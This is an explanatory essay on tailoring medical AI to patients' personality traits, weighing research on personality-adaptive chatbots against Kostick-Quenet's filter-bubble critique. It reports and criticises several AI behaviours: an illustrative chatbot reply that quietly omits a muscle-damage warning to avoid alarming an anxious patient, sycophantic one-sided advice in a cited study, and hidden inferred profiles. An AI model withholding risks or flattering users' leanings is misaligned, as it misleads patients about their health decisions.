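# Personalising medical AI to patients' personality traits: the risks and the case against

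## What tailoring a medical AI to a patient's personality means

Personality tailoring means changing an AI system's output to fit its user's personality traits. In medicine, the system might be a chatbot that answers health questions, a voice agent that phones patients between appointments, or an app that coaches people on sleep and exercise. Many of these run on large language models, the type of text-generating system behind ChatGPT, which can be instructed to change their tone, length and emphasis. Supporters hope that patients will understand and follow advice better when it is presented in a way that suits them. Critics worry that a system will misjudge a patient's personality, or use an accurate assessment to steer her decisions.

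A personality trait is a lasting tendency in how a person thinks, feels and behaves, unlike a temporary state such as fear before an operation or low mood after bad news. The standard model of traits, the Big Five, scores people on openness (curiosity and interest in new ideas), conscientiousness (self-discipline and order), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth and willingness to cooperate) and neuroticism (proneness to worry, low mood and other negative emotions). Neuroticism is not a diagnosis, and many healthy people score high on it.

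Traits and states describe only part of a person. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) follow personality psychologists in placing traits and states at opposite ends of a continuum, with a person's goals and plans in the middle. A woman might be frightened tonight, want above all to avoid a stroke like her mother's, and have been a worrier since school. Software can detect any one of these without the others, and can easily mistake one for another.

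### Four things a system can adapt to

*Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), defines personalisation broadly, as a system adapting its behaviour to whatever it knows or can infer about the individual user. For a health assistant, that covers at least four kinds of information.

Clinical facts are the least controversial basis for tailoring. Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* gives the example of an assistant that considers a user's history of migraines when she asks about a headache, as a competent doctor would. Stated preferences are things the patient has asked for, such as shorter answers or calls in the evening. Values are what she cares about when a decision involves a trade-off, such as whether she would accept daily pills and their side effects for a lower chance of a heart attack.

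Personality differs from the other three because patients rarely supply it. People tell a chatbot which medicines they take, but few say that they are low in agreeableness, so the system has to give them a personality test or infer their traits.

Designers often put all of this into one profile. *Toward personalized persuasive social robots for behavior change in healthcare* (Maalouly, Rossi and Rossi, 2026) lists occupation, education, personality, decision-making style and moral values as possible parts of a single user model. In one of its examples, an agent helps a 45-year-old teacher to quit smoking. The agent mentions the stress of grading, a fact about the teacher's job, and then appeals to the teacher's "organized nature", a claim about conscientiousness. A trial of such an agent could find that it helped people quit without showing that tailoring to personality contributed.

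### From signals to a reply

The system first collects signals from the patient, such as her messages, her voice on a call, her answers to a questionnaire, and perhaps the times of day she writes. It then turns these into a description of her, either by measurement or by inference.

Measuring personality means giving a questionnaire and scoring it. In the Google DeepMind trial of relationship advice, participants completed an intake survey that took a median of 26 minutes, and a language model rewrote the results in plain English. Its instructions were to describe high neuroticism as "often worries or feels stressed".

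A medical AI can infer a patient's personality without a questionnaire. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt for having a model rate one speaker in a dialogue on each Big Five trait, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), based mainly on tone, word choice and interaction style. The speakers were AI agents, but a developer could apply the same approach to a patient's chat history. This would produce an inferred profile, which the patient did not provide and may never see.

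A system can even adapt to personality without recording a label. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) uses AI agents as simulated customers, each with one assigned trait, and compares three versions of the system that serves them. One version receives no personality information, one is only instructed to adapt to whatever personality shows in the dialogue, and one receives the correct trait. If the second approach works on patients, replies will vary with personality even though no file labels a patient "neurotic".

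The system can then discard its description of the patient when the conversation ends or keep it for later conversations, a feature companies call memory. Dash and colleagues examined 2,050 memory entries from the accounts of ChatGPT users who had donated their data. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without an explicit request from the user. About half (52%) of all entries held psychological content. Most of those recorded a desire or goal, and far fewer recorded an emotion. The researchers' coding scheme had no category for traits, so the study doesn't show how often ChatGPT records one. Some entries come close to describing a trait, such as a note that a user has a fear of failure, particularly over career decisions.

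The description then has to reach the model while it writes. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the methods into three families:

- With prompting, the developer adds the description to the instructions that the model reads before it answers.
- With retrieval, a separate store holds a larger body of information and the system fetches what seems relevant. The replies can only be as good as the fetching.
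- With training, or fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model itself to a user's past choices. This takes a lot of data about each user, costs more, and can fit the model too closely to individual habits.

Prompting is the easiest of these methods for personality, since a Big Five profile fits in a sentence. Memory makes it easier to reuse that sentence, and *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have all adopted memory that persists across sessions.

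Finally, the system can change the style of its reply, the substance, or both. Style includes tone, length, order and wording, and substance includes the facts, risks, options and recommendations.

### The statin example

Ruth, an invented patient, is 61. Her doctor has offered her a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, and she asks a health chatbot what she should know before deciding. Over the past month she has written to the same chatbot about poor sleep, her mother's stroke and, twice, a mole. From these messages the system has labelled her high in neuroticism. The label may be right, or she may just have had a bad month.

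An untailored reply could read:

> A statin lowers your cholesterol, and with it your risk of a heart attack or stroke. Some people get mild muscle aches. A statin can also raise blood sugar slightly. In rare cases it causes serious muscle damage, so muscle pain or weakness that you cannot explain is a reason to call your doctor promptly.

Here is a reply with the style changed and the substance kept:

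> You may take this medicine for years, so it makes sense to ask about it first. A statin lowers your cholesterol, which lowers your risk of a heart attack or stroke. Some people get mild muscle aches, and your blood sugar may rise slightly. Serious muscle damage is rare, but muscle pain or weakness that you can't explain is a reason to call your doctor promptly.

And here is one that also spares Ruth the frightening part:

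> You may take this medicine for years, so it makes sense to ask about it first. A statin lowers your cholesterol, which lowers your risk of a heart attack or stroke. You might notice mild muscle aches, as some people do, and your blood sugar may go up slightly.

The last reply leaves out the one symptom that should send Ruth to her doctor, though every sentence in it is true. It also tells her to expect muscle aches, which gives her a reason to ignore that symptom if it comes. She sees only the reply she gets, so she has nothing to compare it with. An instruction to avoid alarming an anxious user might be enough to cause the omission, even if nobody asked for it.

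### Who chooses the tailoring, and who reads the result

Ruth did not ask for any of this, though she could have. Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *I wanted it to feel more personal*, distinguish customisation, in which users shape the AI themselves, from personalisation by algorithm (many other writers use the two words interchangeably). Their 169 respondents had customised chatbots for practical help, for companionship and, in some cases, to get more pushback. A worrier who wants a chatbot to challenge her can say so, whereas a system that has only classed her as a worrier would probably avoid challenging her.

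Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The doctor will speak as you prefer?*, propose a medical version. They had GPT-4 play four kinds of doctor for patients to choose from:

| Style | What the AI doctor does |
|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Decides what is best and tells the patient what to do |
| Informative | Gives the facts and makes no recommendation |
| Interpretive | Helps the patient to understand her own values first |
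| Deliberative | Discusses which values should matter most and nudges her towards the best choice |

This was a proof of concept, and the researchers had not tested it on real patients. The patient knows which doctor she picked, but her choice can change the content of the consultation as well as the doctor's manner, since the paternalistic doctor recommends a treatment and the informative one does not.

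In ordinary products too, settings meant to change only the style of an answer can change its content. ChatGPT offers preset personalities such as Friendly, Candid and Efficient, and OpenAI says that these only guide how ChatGPT communicates. In one of OpenAI's sample questions, a user has waited an hour for a reply to a message and wonders if she is overthinking it. With the Professional setting, ChatGPT answers that she probably is, but with the Efficient setting it answers that she cannot conclude anything without more data. Such a difference could matter in a medical conversation.

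The risks also depend on who reads the output. A patient-facing system replies to Ruth directly, while a clinician-facing system gives a professional something like a draft letter or a summary of her questions. Her doctor could spot the missing warning, but a doctor who reads "high in neuroticism" at the top of a summary might take her next complaint less seriously, however the system words its replies.

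### What companies sell in late 2026

Researchers use the term "personality-adaptive conversational agent" (PACA) for a chatbot built to infer users' traits and adjust its own expressed personality to them. None of the makers of the best-known health products claims to have built one.

The closest example in name is the "dynamic personality" of the agents made by Hippocratic AI, which hold spoken conversations with patients. In *The Human Touch in AI*, Aggarwal describes how these agents shift tone, style and approach to suit the situation. An agent might be calming with a patient who is anxious before surgery, urgent with one who reports severe chest pain, and lightly humorous in a routine follow-up. In each case the agent adjusts its own personality to the patient's state and circumstances, and Aggarwal does not claim that it works out the patient's personality.

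Hippocratic AI also sells a memory feature called "Patient Continuum". According to Chaurasia's *Improving Patient Engagement Through Personalized Interactions*, it stores things patients mention that medical records leave out, such as a wish to exercise in a warmer pool, and retrieves them in later calls. It does not class patients by trait. The company reports that patients spent 74.1% more time talking to the agents across 16,046 calls, but talking time measures engagement rather than health. Chaurasia acknowledges that language models without special training can bring up such memories in ways that seem awkward "or even manipulative".

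The big consumer assistants work from facts about users and their goals. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* describes a service for US users that connects to medical records and fitness data and keeps a profile of conditions, medicines and family history. When OpenAI launched its health service in January 2026, it kept health memories separate from the user's other chats. If memory is on, health conversations can now create memories that personalise later chats, as OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) confirms, although users can still keep them separate in a project. Microsoft's Copilot Health keeps an editable profile of age, sex, health history and goals, and stores it separately from other Copilot conversations.

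Google's coach, which left preview in May 2026, starts with a conversation about the user's goals, routine, equipment and injuries. Google advertises it as "a coach that actually knows you". According to Google's *Personal health coach built with Gemini*, written for the preview version, the coach automatically saves notes on things like past injuries and favourite exercises. Neither Google nor its two rivals claims to infer personality.

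One seller, Upfront, does claim to profile patients psychologically, an idea it came to through marketing. Now part of the US company Health Catalyst, it uses 12 questions to sort people into five segments by their "personality- and attitudinally-driven motivations". Health Catalyst describes Self Achievers as motivated by goals and progress, and Willful Endurers as living in the here and now. The segments are not Big Five traits, and they guide outreach messages rather than an AI's medical advice. Health Catalyst reports that Lehigh Valley Health Network, a US hospital group, used them to target advertising at prospective patients.

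A company's claims do not fully describe what its system does, and users can check only part of it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary shown to users may omit details, and that the list of sources under a reply may not show everything that shaped it. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested five commercial assistants, including ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, using accounts for invented people. On average, the memory that users could see revealed about 20% fewer of these people's personal details than the assistants had stored.

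## The case for adapting to personality

Supporters of personality tailoring have made their most detailed argument in mental health care. *Designing Personality-Adaptive Conversational Agents for Mental Health Care* (Ahmad, Siemon and colleagues, 2022) proposes a chatbot, the PACA, that would adjust to each patient as good therapists do. The paper cites a shortage of care. About one person in four has a mental health problem at some point in life, but the world has only nine mental health workers for every 100,000 people. Chatbots could help people who are waiting for treatment or are too ashamed to seek it, but the prominent therapy chatbots of the time (Woebot, Wysa and Tess) each had one fixed personality for every user.

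### The theory behind the design

The design combines two theories. According to the first, "computers are social actors", people respond to social cues from a computer much as they would to cues from a person. In earlier experiments, people judged whether a program was extraverted or introverted by how strong its language was and how confident it sounded. The second is the Big Five, along with research suggesting that traits show in how people talk. Extraverts, for example, tend to talk more and hesitate less, and agreeable people pay more compliments. If both theories are right, software could estimate a user's traits from her messages and express a suitable personality in its replies.

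Neither theory establishes which personality is suitable. Several earlier prototypes matched their traits to the user's, but a chatbot that matched a very neurotic user would sound worried, and that user might do better with a calm one.

Ahmad and colleagues showed 60 people a mock conversation between a chatbot called Raffi and a user called Jules, and surveyed them about what they wanted from such an agent. Many wanted it to be always available, remember past conversations and keep their data safe, but they disagreed about its manner. Some wanted a witty, outgoing companion and others a calm, reserved one, and they were also divided on emojis. The researchers concluded that the agent should adapt. But the survey does not show that introverts and extraverts want different manners, and without that link, knowing a user's traits would not help the agent choose the manner she prefers.

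### Six principles and six experts

The researchers then wrote six principles for designers and discussed them with four psychiatrists, a psychologist and a social worker trained as a therapist.

| Principle | What designers should do | What the experts said |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive support | Make the agent available at all hours and have it check in on the user | Helpful for anxious or depressed patients who don't seek help, but a patient with paranoia might feel watched. The researchers added that the user must agree to the schedule. |
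| Competence | Give the agent specialist knowledge and therapeutic techniques | Essential, though four of the six doubted that it could match a conversation with a human therapist |
| Transparency | Have the agent explain safety and privacy | A precondition for trust. Two wanted it to have a professional's duty of secrecy. |
| Social role | Let users choose a role for it, such as friend or therapist | A permanent "friend" might never raise unpleasant topics. The researchers added that it can switch roles to help therapy along. |
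| Anthropomorphism | Let users choose between text, voice and an on-screen character | Good for patients who would rather write than talk, but one expert feared that people would come to depend on a very human-like agent |
| Personality adaptivity | Give the agent the language cues of different personalities, so that it can adapt to the one the user prefers | Particularly important, but the agent must sometimes challenge the patient |

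The fourth and fifth principles let the user choose, which is customisation, and only the sixth depends on the user's personality. All six experts said that capturing a patient's personality was the most valuable ability a personality-adaptive conversational agent (PACA) could have, and one remarked that therapists already behave a little like PACAs.

However, two of the psychiatrists did not want the agent to always fit the patient. One recommended an occasional "provocative style" to get past a patient's reserve, and the other warned against a "people pleaser". The researchers reported these comments but changed the sixth principle only by replacing "communication style" with "personality". Under the final wording, designers should still follow the user's preference.

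Ahmad and colleagues also drew up an example system. The user types or speaks to an interface, and a "personality mining service" estimates her traits from features of her messages, such as the kinds of words she uses. The main application combines this estimate with a database of therapeutic methods and past conversations. It then selects a role, a manner and a degree of human likeness, and another component turns these choices into dialogue.

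No patient used the agent, so the study evaluated only its design and contains no evidence about its effects on anyone's health. One psychiatrist said he would have to try a PACA himself "to see how it really works". The experts came from the researchers' own network and each had less than ten years' experience, and some of the survey respondents had no experience of therapy. The psychiatrists also doubted that a PACA alone could help people with severe illness.

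The researchers themselves worried that users might withdraw from friends and family because a chatbot is easier company. They also worried that the companies running these agents, which have business interests, might share what users confide or delete an agent that someone has come to rely on. They still believed a well-designed agent would do more good than harm, but they had not measured either.

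### What good clinicians already do

Tailoring appeals partly because it resembles good medical care. A doctor who has known Ruth for years knows how much detail she wants and when a joke will help. Zohny and colleagues point out that most patients can't count on this, because how well their doctor communicates is "basically a lottery". Some doctors lack the skill to adapt, and few have time for a long discussion of a patient's values. A language model can talk for as long as a patient needs, in many languages, and adjust to how much the patient understands. It could also take on roles that might be inappropriate for a human doctor, such as playing devil's advocate to challenge the patient's assumptions.

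But clinicians adapt to much more than traits. A doctor notices that a patient is in pain, or has stopped listening, and changes course. Two of the experts Ahmad and colleagues interviewed said that patients usually need several hours of therapy before they slowly open up, whereas a health chatbot may have only a few messages to go on. The comparison with good doctors is therefore a strong argument for a system that checks whether the patient has understood and slows down when she hasn't, but a weaker one for classifying her personality, which such a system doesn't need to do.

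Nobody yet knows, as Zohny and colleagues acknowledge, whether letting patients choose an AI doctor's style improves their understanding, decisions or adherence to treatment.

### Do traits that predict health tell a system how to speak?

Personality predicts how long people live. *Personality and Mortality Risk* (McGeehan, Sutin and colleagues, 2025) combined 28 studies that followed 569,859 people, of whom 43,851 died. The hazard ratio was 0.90 for conscientiousness, which means a death rate 10% lower, in most of the studies for each standard deviation higher on the trait. The ratio was 0.97 for extraversion and 1.03 for neuroticism. Agreeableness showed no clear link, and the link for openness did not hold after a correction for bias from small studies.

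The figure for conscientiousness is the largest of these, but it is uncertain. McGeehan and colleagues found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. One correction for this moved the ratio to 0.97, too close to 1 to rule out chance, while another left a significant effect. They trust the second more, because the first is unreliable when studies differ as much as these do. They call the effects small but important, given how hard it is to influence when people die.

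Other analyses have found stronger links. *Associations of Personality Trait Level and Change With Mortality Risk* covers 11 long-running studies and found ratios of 0.83 for conscientiousness and 1.22 for neuroticism. *Personality and cardiovascular mortality risk*, which is closer to Ruth's situation, followed 43,027 people for about 12 years and found a ratio of 0.82 for conscientiousness and death from coronary heart disease. About 3.8% of participants died of that disease, so one standard deviation more conscientiousness would lower a typical person's risk to roughly 3.1%.

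Supporters can therefore fairly say that personality matters to health, but this doesn't establish how a chatbot should speak to each patient. Suppose that conscientious patients take 90% of their pills and less conscientious patients take 70%, and that a daily reminder adds five percentage points in both groups. Conscientiousness predicts pill-taking well here, yet everyone should get the same reminder. Tailoring would be worthwhile only if the groups responded differently, for example if the reminder helped less conscientious patients but annoyed conscientious ones. Researchers have to test this with trials that compare different messages among people with different traits, because studies of who lives longest can't show it.

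Researchers sometimes recommend personalisation without testing it. *Association between neuroticism and physical activity* (2025), a review of 25 studies, found a correlation of −0.141, meaning that more neurotic people were slightly less active. Neuroticism accounted for about 2% of the variation in activity. The review concludes that neurotic people need "personalized interventions", although the studies only measured neuroticism and activity and did not test any intervention.

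A system could often use more direct information than a personality trait. *Personality Traits and Mediating Pathways to Mortality Risk* (Grogan, Turiano and colleagues, 2023) reviewed seven studies and found that smoking, inflammation, blood pressure and sleep explained part of the link between traits and death. Ruth has already told her chatbot that she sleeps badly, so it can help with that whatever her neuroticism score.

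*Personality nuances and mortality risk* looked at single questionnaire items and found that describing oneself as "active" had the strongest link with survival, with a ratio of 0.79. An app might reasonably encourage inactive people to walk more, but the finding doesn't show how to word the encouragement.

The evidence is also mixed on whether personality predicts if patients take their medicine. McGeehan and colleagues cite earlier work that links conscientiousness to adherence. But *Mediating effect of self-efficacy*, a study of Chinese patients with high blood pressure, found that none of the Big Five traits significantly predicted adherence when the researchers tested the traits alone. Self-efficacy, a patient's confidence that she can manage, did predict it. A chatbot could ask Ruth how confident she feels about taking a pill every day, and her answer would suggest what to discuss next.

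Traits may be more useful for deciding who gets extra help. A clinic with only enough nurses to call some of its patients might call those whose traits suggest they will struggle, though it would still have to decide what the nurses should say.

### The fear of being treated like everyone else

Patients may also reject medical AI because they think it will treat them all alike. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge named this fear "uniqueness neglect" in 2019. The Association for Psychological Science's *I, Psychologist* summarises their 11 surveys of more than 2,500 people. Respondents were less willing to book or pay for a hypothetical diagnostic exam by a machine than by a human, even when told the two were equally accurate. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted more. The preference for a human disappeared when the researchers presented the AI as offering "personalized care" or as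 supporting a human caregiver.

This shows that people want to feel that a medical system sees them as individuals. But Longoni and colleagues changed how they described the service and did not tailor it to anyone's personality. A company could make the same promise without keeping it. The respondents also feared that a machine would overlook their symptoms and circumstances, and a label such as "worrier" could make that more likely.

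The same article describes a study that casts doubt on trait labels more generally. Beck and Jackson had 104 students report on their personality, mood and situation an average of 57 times each. They built a separate model for each student to predict loneliness, procrastination and studying. No two students' models had exactly the same predictors, and even the most common link, between energy levels and arguing with friends or family, appeared in only 40% of students. So a system that learns about Ruth over time may find things that are not true of neurotic people in general.

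Other research confirms that people want personalisation, but it doesn't show that they want personality profiles. *Perceptions and Needs of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care to Increase Adoption* (Chew and Achananuparp, 2022) reviews 26 studies and lists more personalisation and customisability among its suggestions for making health AI more acceptable. In one of those studies, physicians thought chatbots knew too little about personal factors to care for every patient.

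For *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design*, Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou (2023) interviewed 17 people in England, who were pregnant or had recently given birth, about a possible AI tool for monitoring labour. The participants valued personalised, holistic care and wanted humans to stay involved in decisions.

### One style cannot suit everyone

Every chatbot has a manner, even if its makers never chose one. A brisk, factual style will suit some patients and put others off, and if millions of people use the same assistant, it will put off the same kinds of people every time. The disagreements in the PACA survey make this plausible. Keeping one style for everyone is therefore also a choice with drawbacks, and critics of tailoring should weigh them.

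The simplest remedy is to let patients choose, which Zohny and colleagues favour and the fourth and fifth PACA principles support. Inferring personality has an advantage for people who never open a settings menu or can't say what they want. But people may like something that doesn't help them. Critics who compare tailoring to filtered news and search results add that people can be content with a selection that leaves them less informed.

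There is also little evidence that a better fit would improve health. Anisha, Sen and Bain (2024), in *Evaluating the Potential and Pitfalls of AI-Powered Conversational Agents*, reviewed 43 studies of agents for people with chronic diseases. They found a lack of personalised, empathetic agents, but also inadequate evidence that existing agents helped people manage their disease.

### From respecting values to respecting personality

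Some ethicists argue that medical AI must adapt to patients out of respect for them, whether or not adapting improves their health. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, made this argument about patients' values, using the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. To rank treatments, a system has to weigh benefits such as a longer life against worse side effects, and patients disagree about such trade-offs. If these value judgements are "fixed and covert", McDougall argued, medicine could return to paternalism, with a computer in the doctor's old role. McDougall wanted "value-flexible" systems that respond to each patient's treatment goals and so help doctor and patient decide together.

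The bioethicist Ezio Di Nucci replied to McDougall's argument, and *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) later revisited the exchange. One objection to McDougall is that giving evidence-based advice is different from making the decision. A system can report which treatment works best on average and leave the patient and her doctor to weigh the trade-offs. This helps only if the advice is separate from the values, and a single ranked list can make them hard to tell apart.

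The argument about values doesn't extend easily to personality, although both are personal and vary between patients. A value can give a patient a reason to prefer one treatment to another, which a trait usually can't do. If Ruth would accept muscle aches to avoid a stroke like her mother's, that counts in favour of the statin. Her being a worrier doesn't count for or against it, and she may still want to hear every risk. By leaving out the warning about muscle damage, the chatbot put her peace of mind ahead of information without telling her, so McDougall's complaint about covert values would apply to its reply.

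The argument extends to personality in one limited way. Patients often need a conversation to work out what they value, and some speak more freely to a gentle listener and others to a blunt one. That is a reason to adapt the style of the conversation while keeping its substance the same, and to ask patients which style they want.

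## The case against

Kristin Kostick-Quenet, who works at a medical ethics centre at Baylor College of Medicine, warns in *A caution against customized AI in healthcare* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025) that an AI system fitted to its users' preferences can withhold information they need. She writes mainly about clinicians, so her argument applies more directly to Ruth's doctor than to Ruth. Critics have to add several claims of their own to turn it into an argument against tailoring AI to patients' personalities.

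### Kostick-Quenet's argument

Her argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers customise AI tools because people are readier to accept and use a tool that suits their preferences.
2. A tool that suits people's preferences tends to filter out information that conflicts with those preferences and with the biases behind them.
3. Good medical decisions depend on some of that information.
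4. So developers should customise medical AI cautiously and deliberately wherever people need a wide range of views to decide impartially.

Kostick-Quenet accepts some customisation and does not call for a ban. She is concerned about medical knowledge as a whole as well as individual decisions. If every doctor's software shows them what they expect, fewer doctors will come across a surprising result and follow it up.

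The second premise is the most open to dispute, because a tool can suit a preference without filtering anything. A doctor who prefers drug doses in a table loses nothing when she gets one. Problems arise when her preference concerns what she is told rather than how it is presented, or when the software can't distinguish between the two. If she always skips the paragraph on rare side effects, software that learns only from her skipping will drop it, whether she knows it by heart or is making a mistake.

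### Discovering knowledge and delivering it

Kostick-Quenet distinguishes customising AI to discover knowledge from customising it to deliver knowledge agreeably. A hospital customises for discovery when, for example, it adjusts a model to its own patients to predict kidney failure more accurately. If the vendor then sets the model to show a warning only when the doctor is likely to agree with it, that is customisation for delivery, which makes the tool more agreeable to the doctor but no more accurate.

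Two of her examples are radiology and medical scribes, the AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. In radiology, AI can find patterns in scans that nobody had thought to look for. But software that learned which findings a particular radiologist usually acts on, and marked only those, would reinforce the radiologist's blind spots. A scribe that learns a doctor's phrasing saves her time. But if it also learns to leave out the complaints she tends to omit, the next doctor to read the notes may never find out that the patient mentioned them.

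Following a preference about delivery can also make the content more accurate. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), doctors asked for more cautious wording because "we tend to hedge more in medicine", and one wanted the wording to reflect the strength of the evidence. Some also wanted the AI scribe to record what they had said instead of producing its own version. A scribe that writes the same way for everyone can also lose information. One clinician in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* worried about losing an individual clinical voice.

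The distinction between making advice more accurate and making it more agreeable is still useful, for patients as well as doctors. Ruth's chatbot can give her more accurate advice about statins if it asks which other medicines she takes, whereas leaving out the risk of muscle damage because she seems anxious only makes the advice more agreeable.

### What developers say about customisation

Some developers of medical AI share the concern. Guhan, Hurley and colleagues interviewed 20 developers in 2023 (a table in the paper lists 21) for *Developer Insights into Designing AI-Based Computer Perception Tools* (2025). These tools use cameras, microphones, phones and wearable sensors to look for signs of conditions such as depression, autism and Tourette syndrome. Many of the developers were enthusiastic about customising the tools to their users, mostly clinicians, but some saw risks as well as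 benefits in doing so.

One developer's account supports the first premise and shows why the second is worrying. The developer said that doctors talk about accuracy but are more likely to adopt a tool that resembles their own practice. They sometimes reject a tool's output because they would have done the job differently. When the developer points out that their own reading is unlike any other human expert's, they answer, "Yeah, I don't care. I want it to look like me".

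Clinicians elsewhere have asked for similar things. A participant in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* wanted a record system that would adapt to the user's patterns and save clicks. A review of qualitative studies, *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, suggests that customisation could help protect clinicians' autonomy, though it also calls for AI to broaden their perspective. These reports all describe what people want or expect, and don't measure how much customisation increases a tool's use.

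The interviews give weaker support to the worry about too much customisation. Guhan and colleagues attribute it to "at least one developer" in their results section but to "several" in their discussion. Kostick-Quenet also co-wrote the paper, and the discussion cites her article for the same point. The interviews took place before her article came out, so the developers weren't repeating her, but the paper doesn't independently confirm her argument.

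The developers also said that what patients see should not cause unnecessary anxiety. An instruction like that could mean Ruth is not warned about muscle damage.

### How good is the comparison with social media?

The fear that customisation hides information is familiar from debates about online news. Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" in 2011 for the narrow selection people may get when software chooses what to show them based on their past behaviour. Critics usually claim that such software changes what people see and that this changes what they believe. Recent experiments support the first claim much more strongly than the second.

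*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site that imitated YouTube. An earlier version, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), describes the method. Participants watched a political video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. Some got recommendations that mostly shared the slant of the video they had just seen, and others got an equal mix of both sides. The slant changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but barely changed their opinions. The researchers note that their design can't rule out effects from long exposure or on especially susceptible people.

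In a longer experiment on X, formerly Twitter, Gauthier and colleagues assigned users to either X's own selection of posts or a chronological feed for seven weeks. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) reports that people who switched to X's selection moved towards more conservative opinions, but people who switched away from it did not move back. One reason is that X's selection had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching away. Neither switch affected hostility between supporters of the two parties.

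In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues tested five alternative ways of choosing posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. Their 9,386 participants used a browser extension that changed their feeds for up to six months around the 2024 US election. On average, the new feeds narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. One of the five added news from 95 credible sources, but its users did not know significantly more about the news. This is a reason to doubt that showing people information is enough to inform them.

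Such experiments may miss part of the effect because the comparison group is never fully free of the algorithm. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that people with a chronological feed still see posts that others found through the algorithm and shared.

The small effects on political opinion offer little reassurance about medicine. Many people have held their political views for years and hear about politics from many sources, whereas Ruth may know almost nothing about statins. She also gets one answer from a chatbot, compared with hundreds of posts from a feed. And she can be harmed without any change in her outlook if she doesn't know to call her doctor about unexplained muscle pain. However, her doctor or the leaflet in the packet could give her the missing warning. The comparison with social media shows that software can narrow what people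 see, but it is little help in estimating how much harm this would do in medicine.

### Evidence from searches and chatbots

Studies of people looking for information are closer to Ruth's situation. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies, many of them on health, with 9,906 participants. In one, 713 people each named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about and wrote a search term to find out more. People who suspected it was healthy tended to search for benefits, and people who suspected it was unhealthy tended to search for risks. Only 8% said they were trying to confirm what they believed.

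The wording of a search affected people's beliefs and choices. Leung and Urminsky assigned 346 students to search Google for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then offered them an energy drink to take home. Among those who had read about benefits, 52% took the caffeinated version, compared with 36% of those who had read about risks. Another study used an older version of ChatGPT to answer pairs of opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". The answers mentioned the other side, but readers' beliefs still differed in the direction of the query. So an answer can include every important fact and still lead people to different conclusions depending on what it emphasises.

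Chatbots may also encourage one-sided questions. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), people who used one of two AI search systems asked more questions that fitted their existing attitude than people who used ordinary web search. On the researchers' measure of this tendency, the AI groups averaged 15% and 16%, while the web group averaged 1.5%. Adding references to the AI's answers made no difference.

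These results support Kostick-Quenet's concern about narrow information, but they also complicate it, because they show that systems not customised to anyone can give unbalanced answers too. A worried patient who asks whether statins destroy muscle will probably get an answer about muscle damage from any chatbot.

The most direct test of whether AI advice creates filter bubbles found evidence against the idea. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make non-medical decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The chatbot then offered 63% more arguments for that leaning than against it, yet people with opposite leanings ended up closer together than people who had no chatbot. The gap between them shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. When the researchers told the chatbot to side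 with users more strongly, the gap shrank less but still didn't grow. People seem to have learned something from the advice despite its slant.

This is good evidence that one-sided advice can be better than none. But it doesn't show that one-sided advice is as good as balanced advice, and the weaker result with the more agreeable chatbot suggests it isn't. The chatbot also adapted only to a leaning the person had just stated, not to their personality.

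### Does it matter how recommender systems learn?

Kostick-Quenet describes recommender systems, the software that selects videos, posts and products for people, as a form of inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward and the system learns behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it. If a doctor keeps dismissing an alert, for example, the system might infer that the doctor wants to save time on alerts that are usually wrong.

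Most commercial recommenders work more simply. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) explains that they gather a wide set of candidate items, score each by how likely the user is to react in a desired way, such as sharing a post or spending time on it, and put the highest-scoring items first. A system like this can predict that the doctor will dismiss the next alert without representing any reason for the dismissal.

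The argument still holds after this correction, because any system that selects by past behaviour can filter out what people need. A system that predicts reactions may even do this more readily than one that infers goals. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views disproportionately reflect quick, emotional responses and so are an imperfect guide to what people want or value.

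The difference matters more when choosing a remedy. If a system correctly inferred that Ruth most wants to stay healthy, that would be a reason to keep the warning about muscle damage. If it only predicted which replies she would like, better predictions could make it more likely to drop the warning. A chatbot whose instructions just describe the patient as "high in neuroticism" may do neither, in which case what it leaves out depends on how the model interprets those words.

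### Constructive friction

Kostick-Quenet proposes constructive friction as an alternative to agreeable delivery. This means deliberately showing people information or views they would not have chosen, so that they stop and reflect. For example, a radiology tool might display a reading that conflicts with the radiologist's before she signs her report.

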